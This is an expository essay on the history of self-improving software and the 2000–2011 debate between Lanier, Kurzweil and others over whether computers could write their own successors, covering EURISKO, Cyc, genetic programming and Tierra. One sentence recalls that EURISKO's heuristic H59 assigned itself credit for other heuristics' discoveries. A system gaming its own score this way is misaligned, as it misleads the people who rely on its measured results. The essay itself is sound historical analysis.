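EURISKO looked for new heuristics by making small changes to the code of existing ones. At first, some heuristics had conditions or actions that ran to more than a page of code, and a small change to that much code usually breaks it. Over six years, Lenat divided the code among more and more specialised slots, until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then began to produce good heuristics. But EURISKO needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found, and although it could suggest some, Lenat had designed most of the notation himself. The program could improve its heuristics only as long as the notation suited them, and it was much less able to improve the notation.

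Researchers disagreed about how well anyone had tested this explanation. Haase praised Lenat for investigating his own program's failure, which Haase thought was unusual in AI. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up experiments to find out what caused its successes and failures.

### Cyc and hand-entered knowledge

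Lenat came to think that his programs had failed to grow because they knew too little about the world. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to have people spend a decade entering a large store of everyday facts and heuristics, such as the fact that nothing can be in two places at once. They wanted to overcome brittleness, a program's tendency to fail on problems its builders had not foreseen.

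Cyc was meant to become easier to extend as it grew. As Lenat and colleagues put it, "the more we know, the more we can learn." A person adding a fact could copy a similar entry and edit it, and a bigger store was more likely to contain a close match. Cyc would also do some of the editing itself, by analogy. If it had a record that treating disease resembles fighting a war, with bacteria as soldiers and drugs as weapons, it could draft a medical version of a military heuristic.

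Lenat reported in 1995 that Cyc had taken about 100 person-years of work, and that people had written roughly a million statements for it by hand. Each statement may have made the next one easier to add, but Cyc could not yet take over the work.

### Genetic programming

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, avoided having to write down expert knowledge. In *Genetic Programming* (1992) he began with a population of random programs and let variation and selection improve them. The programmer supplied the building blocks, such as arithmetic operations, and a way to score the results.

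In a small example of one round, the task is to find a program that computes x² + x, and a program's score is its total error for x = 1, 2 and 3.

| Program | Results | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Target: x² + x | 2, 6, 12 | 0 |
| A: x × x + 1 | 2, 5, 10 | 3 |
| B: x + x | 2, 4, 6 | 8 |
| C: 3 × x | 3, 6, 9 | 4 |
| D: x − 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 17 |

Programs with lower errors have a better chance of becoming parents. Suppose A and B become parents. The computer picks a random part of each, here the 1 in A and the second x in B, and swaps them. One offspring is x × x + x, which is exactly right. The other is x + 1, which has an error of 11 and is worse than either parent. A typical run used 500 or more programs in each of about 50 rounds, so it tested at least 25,000 programs.

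The programs got better at the task, but selection and swapping worked the same way in the last round as in the first, and each new task started from another random population. Koza's second book (1994) described a way to evolve subroutines as well, which are pieces of code that a program can use repeatedly. Later rounds could reuse and recombine whole subroutines, which reduced the work on some larger problems. This was a form of feedback, but Koza had designed the arrangement, and the improvements did not accumulate from one task to the next.

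### Evolving the method of evolution

Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed evolving the method itself five years before Koza's first book, in his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. In his scheme, programs at the lowest level attempt a task. Programs at the next level replace Koza's fixed swapping rule: they change the lowest programs, and succeed if the changed programs do better. A further level changes those programs in turn, and there can be any number of levels, so if the scheme worked, programs would also get better at improving other programs.

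The difficulty is the time that testing takes. If an ordinary program takes a second to test, a run of 25,000 tests takes about seven hours. To score a program that changes other programs, the computer may have to do a whole run with it, and testing 25,000 of those one after another would take about 20 years. Lenat had met a milder form of this problem. He estimated that a heuristic took about ten times as much effort to test as an ordinary concept, because the test could involve creating a dozen concepts. Schmidhuber's thesis was mainly a proposal, and he did not have the computing power to show that the higher levels would be worth the extra time.

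Schmidhuber later found an approach that needed less computation. In a method he published with Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering in 1997, a single learner could change how it learned as it worked. It periodically checked whether rewards had come in faster since each change, and it reversed the changes that failed the check. Improvements did affect later learning, but only on small tasks such as navigating a simulated maze. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design, would instead require proof that a change was worthwhile.

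### Tierra

In 1991, Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, described Tierra, a simulation in which he gave programs no task. It started with a program he had written that only copied itself. The copies competed for memory and processor time, and random errors altered some of them. Because a random change ruins most ordinary software, Ray designed a simple machine language in which altered programs often still worked.

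His original program was 80 instructions long. Shorter versions soon appeared, including 45-instruction parasites that had lost their copying code and used a neighbour's. Other programs evolved resistance to the parasites. The shortest program that could copy itself unaided had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps to make a copy, compared with 839 for the original. Some descendants copied three instructions instead of one on each pass through a loop, a trick that human programmers use.

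Tierra's programs reproduced more than five times faster as they got shorter, but they did not get better at designing successors. Ray's simulation still supplied the errors, at rates he had set, and shorter programs were no better at finding useful ones. None of the programs learned to do anything for people, because success depended only on making more copies.

### Lanier's verdict

Lanier had taken part in research of this kind and enjoyed it. In 2000 he wrote that more than a decade of Darwinian work had produced "fascinating and impressive isolated results" but nothing "that would make software in general any better". He cited this in his argument against relying on evolution to supply the starting software.

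The results up to 2000 support his view. In 1990 the computer designer Danny Hillis evolved a procedure for sorting 16 numbers that needed 61 comparisons, one more than the best people had found. Koza and colleagues reported in 1999 that they had evolved several electrical circuits that matched patented designs, including a filter from 1917. These results were impressive, but each was for a particular problem that people had chosen and knew how to score. Evolution had not given programmers a better way to write operating systems or word processors, which they still wrote by hand.

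Lanier's verdict leaves open the possibility that variation and selection could produce better software. In one of Lenat's experiments, EURISKO simulated the evolution of animals. The animals hardly improved with random mutations, but they improved quickly when heuristics learned from earlier generations guided the mutations, so that thicker fur might come with a thicker layer of fat. Darwinian programming up to 2000 may therefore have been weak largely because its changes were random. In the 2020s, researchers began using language models to propose the changes instead.

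## Lanier's objection about the starting software, 2000–2001

Lanier made his objection in three steps:

1. If computers are to design their own successors, somebody has to write the software that starts the process.
2. People have given "absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software".
3. Believers therefore suppose that computers will become smart by themselves and write their own software.

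Lanier said little more about what people can or cannot program and spent much longer on the idea that computers might become smart without anybody programming them to. He thought his colleagues believed this because of Darwin's theory and ever faster hardware.

Lanier published the manifesto on Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's essays. Edge's *archive 2000* (2000) lists thirteen people who commented on the manifesto, including Dennett, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the technology historian George Dyson. Kurzweil replied in July 2001 and addressed the starting software directly.

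### Evolution as a programmer

Lanier thought Darwin's theory appealed to technologists because it is "the closest thing we have to an algorithm for creativity". He accepted that nature needed only evolution to create people. But he saw "intellectual laziness" in hoping that software would evolve by itself, because it meant giving up on understanding the problem.

His main reason for doubt was that evolution seems "brilliant at optimizing, but stupid at strategizing". It makes small changes and keeps the ones that help, so it can get stuck at a local minimum, a design that no small change improves. Suppose that seven designs stand in a row, with errors of 9, 6, 4, 5, 8, 3 and 1, and each change moves one place along it. A process that accepts only improvements goes from 9 to 6 to 4 and then stops, because the designs on either side of 4 are worse. To reach the design with an error of 1, it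 would first have to accept errors of 5 and 8. A person might do that if they saw a reason to expect a better design further on. Koza's genetic programming could sometimes jump over worse designs by swapping whole pieces of code, but the jumps were random.

Lanier's example was the wheel. Evolution has produced feet, claws, fins and paws, but no animal with wheels, even though he thought wheels would be useful in many environments. People, however, invented the wheel. He admitted that this might only mean that hands can produce different inventions than DNA can. But he thought it possible that rational thought does something Darwin's theory cannot explain, even if the ability to think evolved.

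Kurzweil gave three answers. Small wheel-like structures do exist at the scale of proteins, wheels are not much use without roads, and evolution did produce wheels indirectly, by producing people. The point about roads weakens Lanier's example, because the lack of wheels is not a failure of evolution if wheels would not have helped. But the last answer does not support the hope that software will evolve by itself, since evolution took billions of years to produce a species that could plan, and that species invented the wheel by planning.

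Kurzweil agreed with Lanier on the main point. He did not expect anyone to set up a huge evolutionary program and watch human-level intelligence emerge, and he said that Lanier "worries correctly" about such a program getting stuck.

Lanier also doubted that evolving software could change both quickly and deeply, because in every example he knew, the parts of a system that change fast cannot change very much. Germs, for instance, soon become resistant to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He raised this against some of his colleagues, who imagined that a neural network running on the Linux operating system would grow with the hardware until it had a "moment of insight" and rewrote the operating system beneath it.

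Kurzweil replied that evolution speeds up. Its first steps took billions of years, the main body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Human technology continued the acceleration, and the World Wide Web took only a few years. However, natural selection produced the early entries in this series and human engineering produced the late, fast ones, so the series is poor evidence that software could evolve quickly without engineers. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, had already complained that Kurzweil treated the Cambrian explosion and modern inventions "as if these were all of a kind".

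George Dyson welcomed the prospect that Lanier had dismissed. In a comment that McCarty (2000) copied in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, he argued that "lousy code" was bringing the digital universe to life. He cited a 1956 paper in which von Neumann showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts, and claimed that unreliable code on good hardware would give the same results. He expected crashes and muddle to push software towards matching patterns instead of exact addresses, as molecules do when they find each other.

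Von Neumann's method is harder to apply to software. He had several copies of a component vote, which works unless most of them fail at once. A programming mistake is the same in every copy, so the copies would all vote for the wrong answer. Ray had already borrowed pattern matching from molecular biology for Tierra, and his programs evolved without becoming better designers. Dyson ended his comment by praising both the Lord and sloppy instructions, so he may not have meant it as an engineering plan.

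### Kurzweil's plan for the software

Lanier said that believers were waiting for a *deus ex machina*, the god who arrives from nowhere to rescue a play's plot. Kurzweil complained that Lanier had ignored his main thesis, and said that he had a "specific game plan", which was to find out how the brain works and reproduce its methods in software.

Kurzweil described the brain as several hundred regions, each with its own types of neuron and patterns of connection. Researchers would scan them, work out how each one processes information, and write programs that do the same. Instead of imitating each neuron, they could sometimes write a simpler program that did the same job as a whole cluster, often with much less computing. He thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the regions within thirty years.

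Kurzweil's best evidence was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had built software models of more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. The models matched the results of subtle experiments on human listeners. When Watts used them as the first stage of a speech recognition system, the system could pick out one speaker against background noise, which Kurzweil said no earlier system could do.

Watts had shown that engineers could use knowledge of the brain to write better software, at least for part of hearing. An experimenter can play a sound and check whether a model responds as a listener does. Such a check is much harder to run on the brain regions people use to design a program, and Kurzweil gave no example of a working model of those regions. He also pointed out that the speed and bandwidth of brain scanning were doubling every year. But researchers may still not understand the additional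 data that better scans give them.

Kurzweil expected much of the system to consist of self-organising methods, in which a programmer writes a procedure that adjusts itself to examples. He did not expect anybody to program intelligence "link by link", as Lenat's team was doing with Cyc. He used self-organising methods in his own work on pattern recognition. They included neural networks, evolutionary programs and Markov models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the current one. He said these methods could behave in subtle ways that their designers had not predicted, and could become more complex without becoming brittle like hand-written rules. But he warned that they were not an easy short cut to intelligence.

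### The genome argument

Kurzweil used the size of the human genome to argue that the starting software need not be enormous. He put the genome at 800 million bytes, or 23 million with the repetition removed, which is smaller than Microsoft Word. Yet the brain that grows from it has about 100 trillion connections.

The genome is far too small to list the connections. Twenty-three million bytes is 184 million bits, or one bit for about every 540,000 connections. The argument does not depend on Kurzweil's estimate of the repetition, because even the full 800 million bytes would provide only one bit for about every 16,000 connections. He concluded that the genome specifies a process in which the connections start out partly random and the brain then organises itself as the person encounters the world. A newborn has a way of learning, and learns most of what it will know as an adult after birth.

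Turing did not have this evidence when he hoped that the program for his child machine would be short. If they knew what to write, the sixty programmers he imagined could write out 184 million binary digits in a little over eight years.

Lanier's objection is about that condition. Microsoft's programmers wrote Word, which is longer than the compressed genome, but Lanier used Word as an example of bad software. A short program can be much harder to find than a long one, and evolution took a very long time to find the genome.

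The genome is also incomplete as a program. It works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry helps build the brain, and an engineer would have to replace whatever that chemistry contributes. The engineer would also need a substitute for years of seeing, moving and being taught. But the genome specifies the rest of the body too, so the part that matters for learning may be much smaller than 23 million bytes. Kurzweil's argument makes it plausible that a compact learning program exists, but it doesn't show that anybody in 2001 was close to writing it.

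Kurzweil also corrected Lanier's dates. Lanier had predicted a "criticality" in about 2020 in the manifesto, and in the postscript he had placed Kurzweil's singularity about a quarter of the way into the century. Kurzweil replied that 2020 was his date for the hardware alone, and that the singularity might come in 2040 or 2050. He had allowed ten years after the hardware for the software because he did not think a fast enough computer would automatically become smart.

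### Turing's test and bad software

Lanier thought AI researchers had been making the same mistake since Turing. If a judge in Turing's test cannot tell the machine from the person, the machine may have become more like a person, or the judge may have become less intelligent and "less human-like".

He said people lowered themselves in this way every day. For example, Americans borrowed money they did not need because they knew the programs behind their credit ratings would respond well to it. He also complained about the features in Word that guess what the user wants to type. Hardly anybody he asked liked them, and no engineer he met at Microsoft could turn them off completely on his computer.

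Kurzweil answered only part of this. Lanier had predicted that a program would soon win the Loebner prize, an annual contest based on Turing's test. Kurzweil, who had served on its prize committee, pointed out that the contestants talked about set subjects, whereas Turing's judge could ask about anything. He said it was generally accepted that no machine had passed the full test. His reply did not address the credit ratings. Borrowers do what raises their ratings because lenders rely on the program. They need not think it is intelligent, and they would probably act the same way if lenders used a set of printed rules.

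Lanier's point about Turing's test matters less for the starting software, because people don't have to talk to a program that designs programs in order to test it. If it writes a new sorting procedure, they can count the comparisons the procedure makes, and lowering their standards doesn't change the count. A score can still mislead, as Lenat found when EURISKO's heuristic H59 assigned itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Lanier also warned that people would judge superhuman machines about as reliably as they judge the traits of their dogs. This would be a serious problem if nobody could measure what the machines were good at.

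Part of the argument was about consciousness. According to Kurzweil, Brooks commented that Lanier "turns out to be a closet Searlean", a reference to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. Lanier had said that he would not put computers inside his "circle of empathy", the group of beings that deserve to be treated roughly as equals. Kurzweil asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside it, given that computers could already imitate them closely. In *Mindless Thought Experiments*, Lanier describes a similar argument, in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons one at a time, and calls it an "old chestnut". Neither man's view of consciousness determines whether anybody can write the starting software, since a program might design a better program without being conscious.

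Lanier said his primary objection was practical. He argued that people who expected computers to become intelligent were willing to put up with obvious flaws in the software they already had. On what he called a more sophisticated reading, his argument showed a "pragmatic advantage" in not believing in AI. That may be a good reason to want better software, but the belief in AI could have bad effects and still be true.

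In a mailing-list message, *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"*, Anders Sandberg (2000) said that Lanier had dismissed AI with "handwaving". He also thought that the argument from flawed software would apply to engineering in general. Engineers use imperfect tools and make mistakes, but they manage with failsafes, spare parts and quality checks. Sandberg's comparison answers the claim that flawed programmers can never build a dependable system. It doesn't address Lanier's doubt that anyone knew how to build the system at all, because quality checks help only once somebody has that knowledge.

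### Whether Lanier described his opponents fairly

Lanier attributed the predictions he was attacking to Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler. None of them thought that computers would become smart on their own. Kurzweil and Drexler had both suggested copying the brain, Kurzweil in the 1999 book that Lanier cited. Moravec expected people to improve robots in stages, and his paper *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) begins with practical jobs that robots could not yet take over, such as construction and cleaning. Lanier could have argued that each of these plans would fail, but he treated all three men as if they had no plan.

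Lanier's accusation that Kurzweil and others relied on Moore's law was better supported, because they did base their dates mainly on hardware. But he still made Kurzweil sound more extreme than he was. Kurzweil's 1999 book "envisions no singularity" after which people could no longer understand events, according to a review in Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*.

Lanier was also unfair to Turing. He wrote that Turing would grant a winning computer the "moral and intellectual status of personhood". Turing proposed the test to replace the question of whether machines can think, and did not claim that a machine that passed would have any moral status. Lanier also wondered whether Turing had argued for machine sentience as an escape from the hormone treatment forced on him near the end of his life, but Turing's paper came out in 1950, two years before the treatment began.

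Lanier had been more careful about Dennett, only asking whether he accepted the predictions. Dennett's reply on Edge clearly rejected at least one. According to Du Pasquier (2002), in *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*, Dennett called it a foolish fantasy to expect cell repair to make people physically immortal any time soon. He also told Lanier to "grow up and do some real criticism". In *The Computational Perspective*, Dennett argued that the idea of computation had given people their first clear model of how a physical thing could think. Someone could agree with that without predicting that computers will design computers.

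In the passage that McCarty copied, Dennett also asked whether Lanier was arguing in the manifesto that the totalists' dream was impossible, or warning people not to follow them because they might succeed. He decided that the best reading combined the two: the dream is impossible, but people who pursue it will create something else that is evil. He had seen the same tension in Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), and he warned Lanier that people who understood almost nothing about technology would love his message.

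Even Brooks, who had teased Lanier, shared some of his doubts. He told Edge that people keep comparing themselves with the latest technology and get stuck thinking in those terms. As a child he had learned that the brain was a telephone exchange, and later the comparison was to a digital computer. In Edge's *Beyond Computation* (2002), he was puzzled that computer models of living systems were less robust than the real ones, and wondered whether researchers were missing something.

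Some enthusiasts recognised themselves in the manifesto. Dan Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Lanier's losing his edge?*, called it "a really excellent summary" of the beliefs but was sure the name "cybernetic totalism" would not catch on. Sandberg agreed that there was a lot of badly thought-out writing on the subject and admitted to having written some of it. The editor of the Foresight Institute's news item *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"* was less impressed and summed up the argument as "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded."

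Lanier said that many technical colleagues had told him they hoped to see software evolve and hardly cared how it would work. Dyson's comment suggests that some people in his circle thought this way. Lanier's third step is therefore a fairer account of the conversations around him than of the books he named.

### What the missing evidence shows

Lanier wrote that computers would not become superintelligent engineers "if the last half century of progress in software" was a guide to the next. He also saw no evidence that faster hardware would be enough without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", so he left open that somebody might make them. In *Artificial Stupidity*, an article about the manifesto, Damien Cave presented him as making the broader claim that computers are "too dumb to take over the world".

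Lanier's argument could not show that the starting software was impossible. He believed that evolution alone had produced people, who design machines, so on his own view a process that nobody programmed had already produced designers at least once. Whether anybody could do this deliberately, or in much less time, remained in doubt.

The lack of evidence counts for more if people had looked hard. Lenat and others, some of them very capable, had been trying for 24 years, so their results are good evidence that the job was difficult by the methods they used. EURISKO had improved its own rules slightly, so "absolutely no evidence" is a little too strong. But these were small projects on computers that were slow even by the standards of 2000, so their results are much weaker evidence about methods that would need far more computing and data.

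Kurzweil thought Lanier was suffering from "engineer's pessimism", a term his colleague Lucas Hendrich used for being too close to current difficulties to see where a field is going. In 1985, he said, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and could not believe that anyone would finish the rest in 15 years. At a constant rate the work would have taken 10,000 years, but if the amount transcribed doubled every year, it would take less than 14.

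The comparison shows how badly people can misjudge exponential progress, but the biochemists already had a working method and needed to make it faster and cheaper. Lanier objected that nobody had a method for writing the starting software. Doubling a method's speed every year does not help if the method cannot produce that software. Kurzweil's answer was to copy the brain. By 2001, this plan had produced working models of some of the brain's simpler parts.

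Lanier's third step also leaves out an alternative to writing an intelligent program by hand or waiting for one to appear. People can write a program that learns and then train it, as Turing and Good had proposed. Kurzweil's self-organising methods were of this kind. Somebody still has to write software to start the process, so Lanier's first step stands.

Lanier came close to this possibility when he listed three possible futures for tiny robots: they might run old software, evolve as slowly as living things, or soon do new things but depend on people. A learning program whose builders choose its goals, examples and tests would belong in the third group. In 2000, nobody had shown that training could produce a program able to design better programs, so those who predicted one still had to supply the evidence.

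Lanier would probably not have liked such a program. Bryan Moss (2000), in *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"*, read him as saying that evolving a brain is not science. Lanier did complain that AI had become a craft whose practitioners no longer tried to understand their creations, but he also wrote that cultures based on craft "can come up with plenty of useful technologies". He valued understanding for its own sake and did not claim that people could build only what they understood.

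## The dispute over faster hardware and better software, 2000–2011

Lanier expected that in about 30 years a cheap consumer computer might be a million times faster than the one he was writing on in 2000, but he did not expect its software to be much better. Programmers' work hardly improved as machines got faster, which he called the "Great Shame of computer science", and he thought software was actually becoming slower and more bloated. Forecasters who used hardware progress to predict the date of the singularity needed software to keep up, and Kurzweil argued that it would.

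### Brittleness and old code

Lanier put much of the blame on brittleness: "Software breaks before it bends". A table with a loose screw wobbles but still holds plates, whereas one wrong character can stop a program from running. Lenat had used "brittleness" more narrowly, for a program's failure on problems its builders had not foreseen.

If a small mistake can cause complete failure, programmers hesitate to change code that works. Other people then write programs that depend on that code, which makes it even harder to change. Programmers call it legacy code. Lanier had hated the UNIX operating system in the 1970s, and he was dismayed that the industry's great hope in 2000 was Linux, which follows the same design.

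Large programs also contain more pieces that different people wrote at different times, and any two pieces may be incompatible, such as by using different date formats. Ten pieces make 45 pairs, and 100 pieces make 4,950. A common standard prevents most of these conflicts, but only if people agree on it early enough. Lanier expected decades of such trouble in biotechnology, where each software tool required data in its own format and tired researchers had to move it between tools.

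Lanier also blamed the conditions in which programmers work. Making life easier for future programmers takes time and money, so people take shortcuts. Moore's law adds to the pressure, because companies hurry out new versions to exploit each new processor. He thought many of these failings "might arise even if non-human agents were writing the code". If so, machines that design their successors would have some of the same problems as human programmers.

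### Problems that outgrow the machine

Ten years earlier, Lanier's laptop had taken about an hour to index his files for searching. His new laptop was far faster, but indexing took all night. One reason was that disk capacity had grown more than the speed of the connection between the disk and the rest of the computer. If a new disk holds 100 times as much as the old one but the computer can read it only ten times as fast, reading the whole disk takes ten times as long, however fast the processor is. A faster connection would fix this mismatch in the hardware without any improvement in the software.

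Lanier's other reason, which applies more widely, is that doubling the size of many problems more than doubles the work. Suppose a computer can solve a problem with 100 items in an hour, and its replacement is a million times faster.

| How the work grows | Largest problem the new computer can solve in an hour |
|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 100,000,000 items |
| With the square of size | 100,000 items |
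| With the cube of size | 10,000 items |
| Doubles with each extra item | About 120 items |

If the computing work grows with the square of the problem's size, a computer a million times faster can handle a problem 1,000 times larger in the same time, because 1,000 squared is a million. If each extra item doubles the work, the same speedup allows only about 20 more items, because doubling 20 times multiplies the work by about a million. At Lanier's rate for Moore's law, one doubling every year and a half, that speedup would take about 30 years.

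People can often avoid the worst of this by accepting an approximate answer. A program can quickly find a route through 1,000 towns that is nearly as short as the shortest possible one, which is good enough for a delivery company. The mathematics would therefore limit self-designing machines only if design requires exact answers to the hardest kind of problem, or if even approximate answers require too much computation, and Lanier did not show that either was true.

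Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, later applied the same reasoning to the design of minds. Gwern quotes him as supposing that the difficulty grows with the square of the mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

Naam's 70% seems to assume that the team could build only a machine as intelligent as itself. In his example, however, the team has already built one twice as intelligent. If the square rule starts from that achievement, the AI can design a successor about 1.4 times as intelligent as itself, or 2.8 times as intelligent as the team. Later gains shrink, and the sequence levels off at four times the team's intelligence, so there is still no explosion.

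### Fast layers and slow layers

Lanier claimed that the layers of a system that change fast cannot change very much. An operating system changes slowly and gives applications a stable base, and a browser does the same for web pages. A programmer could quickly write an applet, a small program that runs inside a web page, but Lanier thought applets all looked much alike. He believed that the slow layers usually determine the character of the whole system.

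Slow layers are slow because so much depends on them. A change to an operating system can break thousands of applications.

Still, the rule is too strong. Programmers wrote spreadsheets, games and web browsers for processors whose basic instructions had hardly changed, so a layer that changes slowly can support great variety in the layer above. The lower layer limits a program's speed and the equipment it can use much more than what it can compute. A self-improving system has a problem when its ability to design depends on something in a layer it cannot usefully change, as EURISKO's depended on its notation.

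### Brooks and Wirth

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave a more precise account of why software is hard in "No Silver Bullet" (1986). He separated essential difficulty, which belongs to the task, from accidental difficulty, which comes from the tools. A payroll program has to follow every tax rule, including the ones that make little sense, and change whenever the rules change. That difficulty is essential, while clumsy programming languages and long waits for a slow machine are accidental difficulties.

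Better tools can remove only accidental difficulty. If it takes up 40% of programmers' time, removing all of it makes them at most 1.67 times as productive. For a tenfold gain, accidental difficulty would have to take up at least 90% of their time. Brooks therefore predicted that no single development would bring "even one order of magnitude improvement within a decade" in productivity, reliability or simplicity. He thought hardware was the exception that needed explaining, because no other technology had ever become a million times better for its price in 30 years.

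Niklaus Wirth, who designed the Pascal programming language, put more of the blame on people. In "A Plea for Lean Software" (1995), he complained that software was slowing down faster than hardware was speeding up. He blamed deadlines above all, but also customers who could not tell necessary features from attractive ones. He and Jürg Gutknecht had written a system called Oberon to show that software could be smaller. Its core, including a text editor and a compiler, used less than 200 kilobytes. But Oberon did not have to run the many existing programs that commercial customers depended on.

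Microsoft's operating systems grew from 4,000 lines of code to nearly 100 million in 30 years, according to *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US president's council of science and technology advisers (PCAST). Their size doubled about every two years, close to the rate for transistors on a chip. The council accepted Brooks's prediction but thought tools had greatly improved the quality of software. For example, Microsoft's PREfix tool searched code for patterns that suggest mistakes. *Designing a Digital Future* credits it with finding one eighth of the bugs in Windows Server 2003.

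### Kurzweil's examples

Lanier had written that getting computers to do complex tasks "in a reliable but modifiable way", without crashes or security breaches, was "essentially impossible". Kurzweil replied by citing programs that land aircraft and others that monitor patients in critical care. He said he knew of no air crash that automated landing software had caused.

These examples show that complex software can be reliable, but not that it can also be easy to modify. The team that wrote the space shuttle's flight software had a similar record. The journalist Charles Fishman reported in 1996 that the software's last three versions, each 420,000 lines long, had contained one error each. The team had 260 people and spent $35 million a year, and it planned and checked even small changes at length. A program that repeatedly rewrites itself would need to be both reliable and easy to modify,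 or it would need a way to discard failed versions with little effort.

Kurzweil said that computers were slow to respond to a keypress because users kept asking for more functions, which used up the extra speed. This agrees with Wirth about where the speed went. Kurzweil also invited Lanier to try doing a day's work on a 15-year-old computer, which is a good answer to nostalgia for older computers.

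Kurzweil's most detailed example was speech recognition. In 1985, a $5,000 package recognized 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and required the speaker to pause between words. In 2001, a $50 package recognized 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training, handled continuous speech and was much more accurate. But at Kurzweil's rate for hardware, computing had become about 65,000 times cheaper in those 16 years, so his comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from better software. Lanier had also already conceded that speech recognition was improving.

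In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine some 200 million positions a second, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Why the Deep Blues?*, Lanier gave much of the credit to the "clarity and elegance" of its programmers' thinking. He also thought that faster hardware alone would eventually have beaten the champion, and that good software only made it happen sooner.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil compared Deep Blue with Deep Fritz, a program that drew a match with the champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. He estimated that Deep Fritz had 1.3% of Deep Blue's computing power and made up for it by being better at choosing which moves to ignore. If the two programs were equally strong, five years of software progress had offset a nearly 80-fold difference in computing power. But each had played one short match against a different champion, so the evidence that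 they were equal is weak.

The trade is less surprising given how quickly the number of positions to examine grows in chess. Looking one turn further ahead multiplies that number by about six, even for a program that skips hopeless moves, so a program running eighty times faster can look only two or three turns further ahead.

Kurzweil also estimated how fast programmers themselves were improving. He said that teams of three or four people at his companies did in a few months what a dozen or more had done in a year or more 25 years earlier. If "a few months" means three, the labour required had fallen from at least 144 person-months to about ten, which implies that productivity doubled every six or seven years. He put the doubling time at six years for software and one year for hardware.

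Over 30 years, doubling every six years gives a 32-fold gain, while doubling every year gives a gain of about a billion-fold. Kurzweil correctly presented both as exponential growth, but his six-year figure for software fits Brooks's prediction well. Brooks had predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain in a decade, and Kurzweil's figure implies a 3.2-fold gain in a decade from all developments combined.

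Hardware speed and programmer productivity are different things, so dividing the gain in one by the gain in the other does not show how far software has fallen behind. More productive programmers finish a program sooner, but the program may not use the hardware any more efficiently.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil's dates in *Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that running existing software faster would not bring about the singularity, and that writing smarter software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists two alternatives that the argument also has to show will not happen by 2045: duplicating a brain and creating something equivalent from scratch.

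Allen and Greaves believed that understanding gets harder as it advances, an effect they called the "complexity brake". The deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast the brain with a computer, which has billions of identical transistors. Evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, so understanding one may not help much with understanding the next.

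Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and cited only an essay from 2001. He repeated his argument that the brain's design is far simpler than its wiring suggests. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the disagreement is essentially about how fast the understanding needed for software is growing. It also points out that Kurzweil describes software as developing "fast" without comparing its progress with that of hardware or measuring it in years.

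Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that builders need not understand intelligence to produce it, because people can scan and simulate systems that they do not understand. The complexity brake slows AI only if that understanding must come first. That requirement is hard to defend as a general rule, since evolution produced intelligence without understanding anything. Allen and Greaves had a stronger case about the methods available in 2011, since no system then came close to human ability across many subjects.

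### The linear-programming figure

Kurzweil also answered Allen with a measurement from *Designing a Digital Future*. It concerned linear programming, a way of finding the best plan, such as the cheapest factory schedule, when costs and limits are all proportional to the quantities involved. According to the report, one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

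The report credits the example to the mathematician Martin Grötschel. The underlying test appears in slides from Gurobi (2015), a company that sells optimisation software. Robert Bixby, who created the CPLEX program and later co-founded Gurobi, ran old and new versions of CPLEX on the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 computer. The problem had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables.

| Version of CPLEX | Time | Speedup |
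|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 29.8 days | 1 |
| 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

The slides give the 1988 version's running time as 19 days on 2 December and 23 days on 6 December, so it was evidently still running between those dates. The gain from algorithms was therefore measured. The 82-year figure appears to be a calculation, since a computer 1,000 times slower than the Pentium would need 29,800 days, or just under 82 years.

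This is better evidence than the speech packages, because both versions ran on the same hardware. But it comes from a single problem, on which the gain was unusually large. For linear programs between 1988 and 2004, Bixby put the typical speedup at about 3,300 times from algorithms and 1,600 times from machines, so algorithms still contributed more than hardware.

Some of the improvement also came from a low starting point. Bixby (2002) quotes earlier researchers who had found some linear programs hard to solve even with IBM's highly praised commercial software. Gurobi (2017) reported "little progress since 2004" in algorithms for linear programming, so the fast progress had ended about seven years before Kurzweil cited the figure in 2011. Algorithms for mixed integer programming, where some quantities must be whole numbers, had continued to improve. According to Grötschel, they became about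 30,000 times faster between 1991 and 2008.

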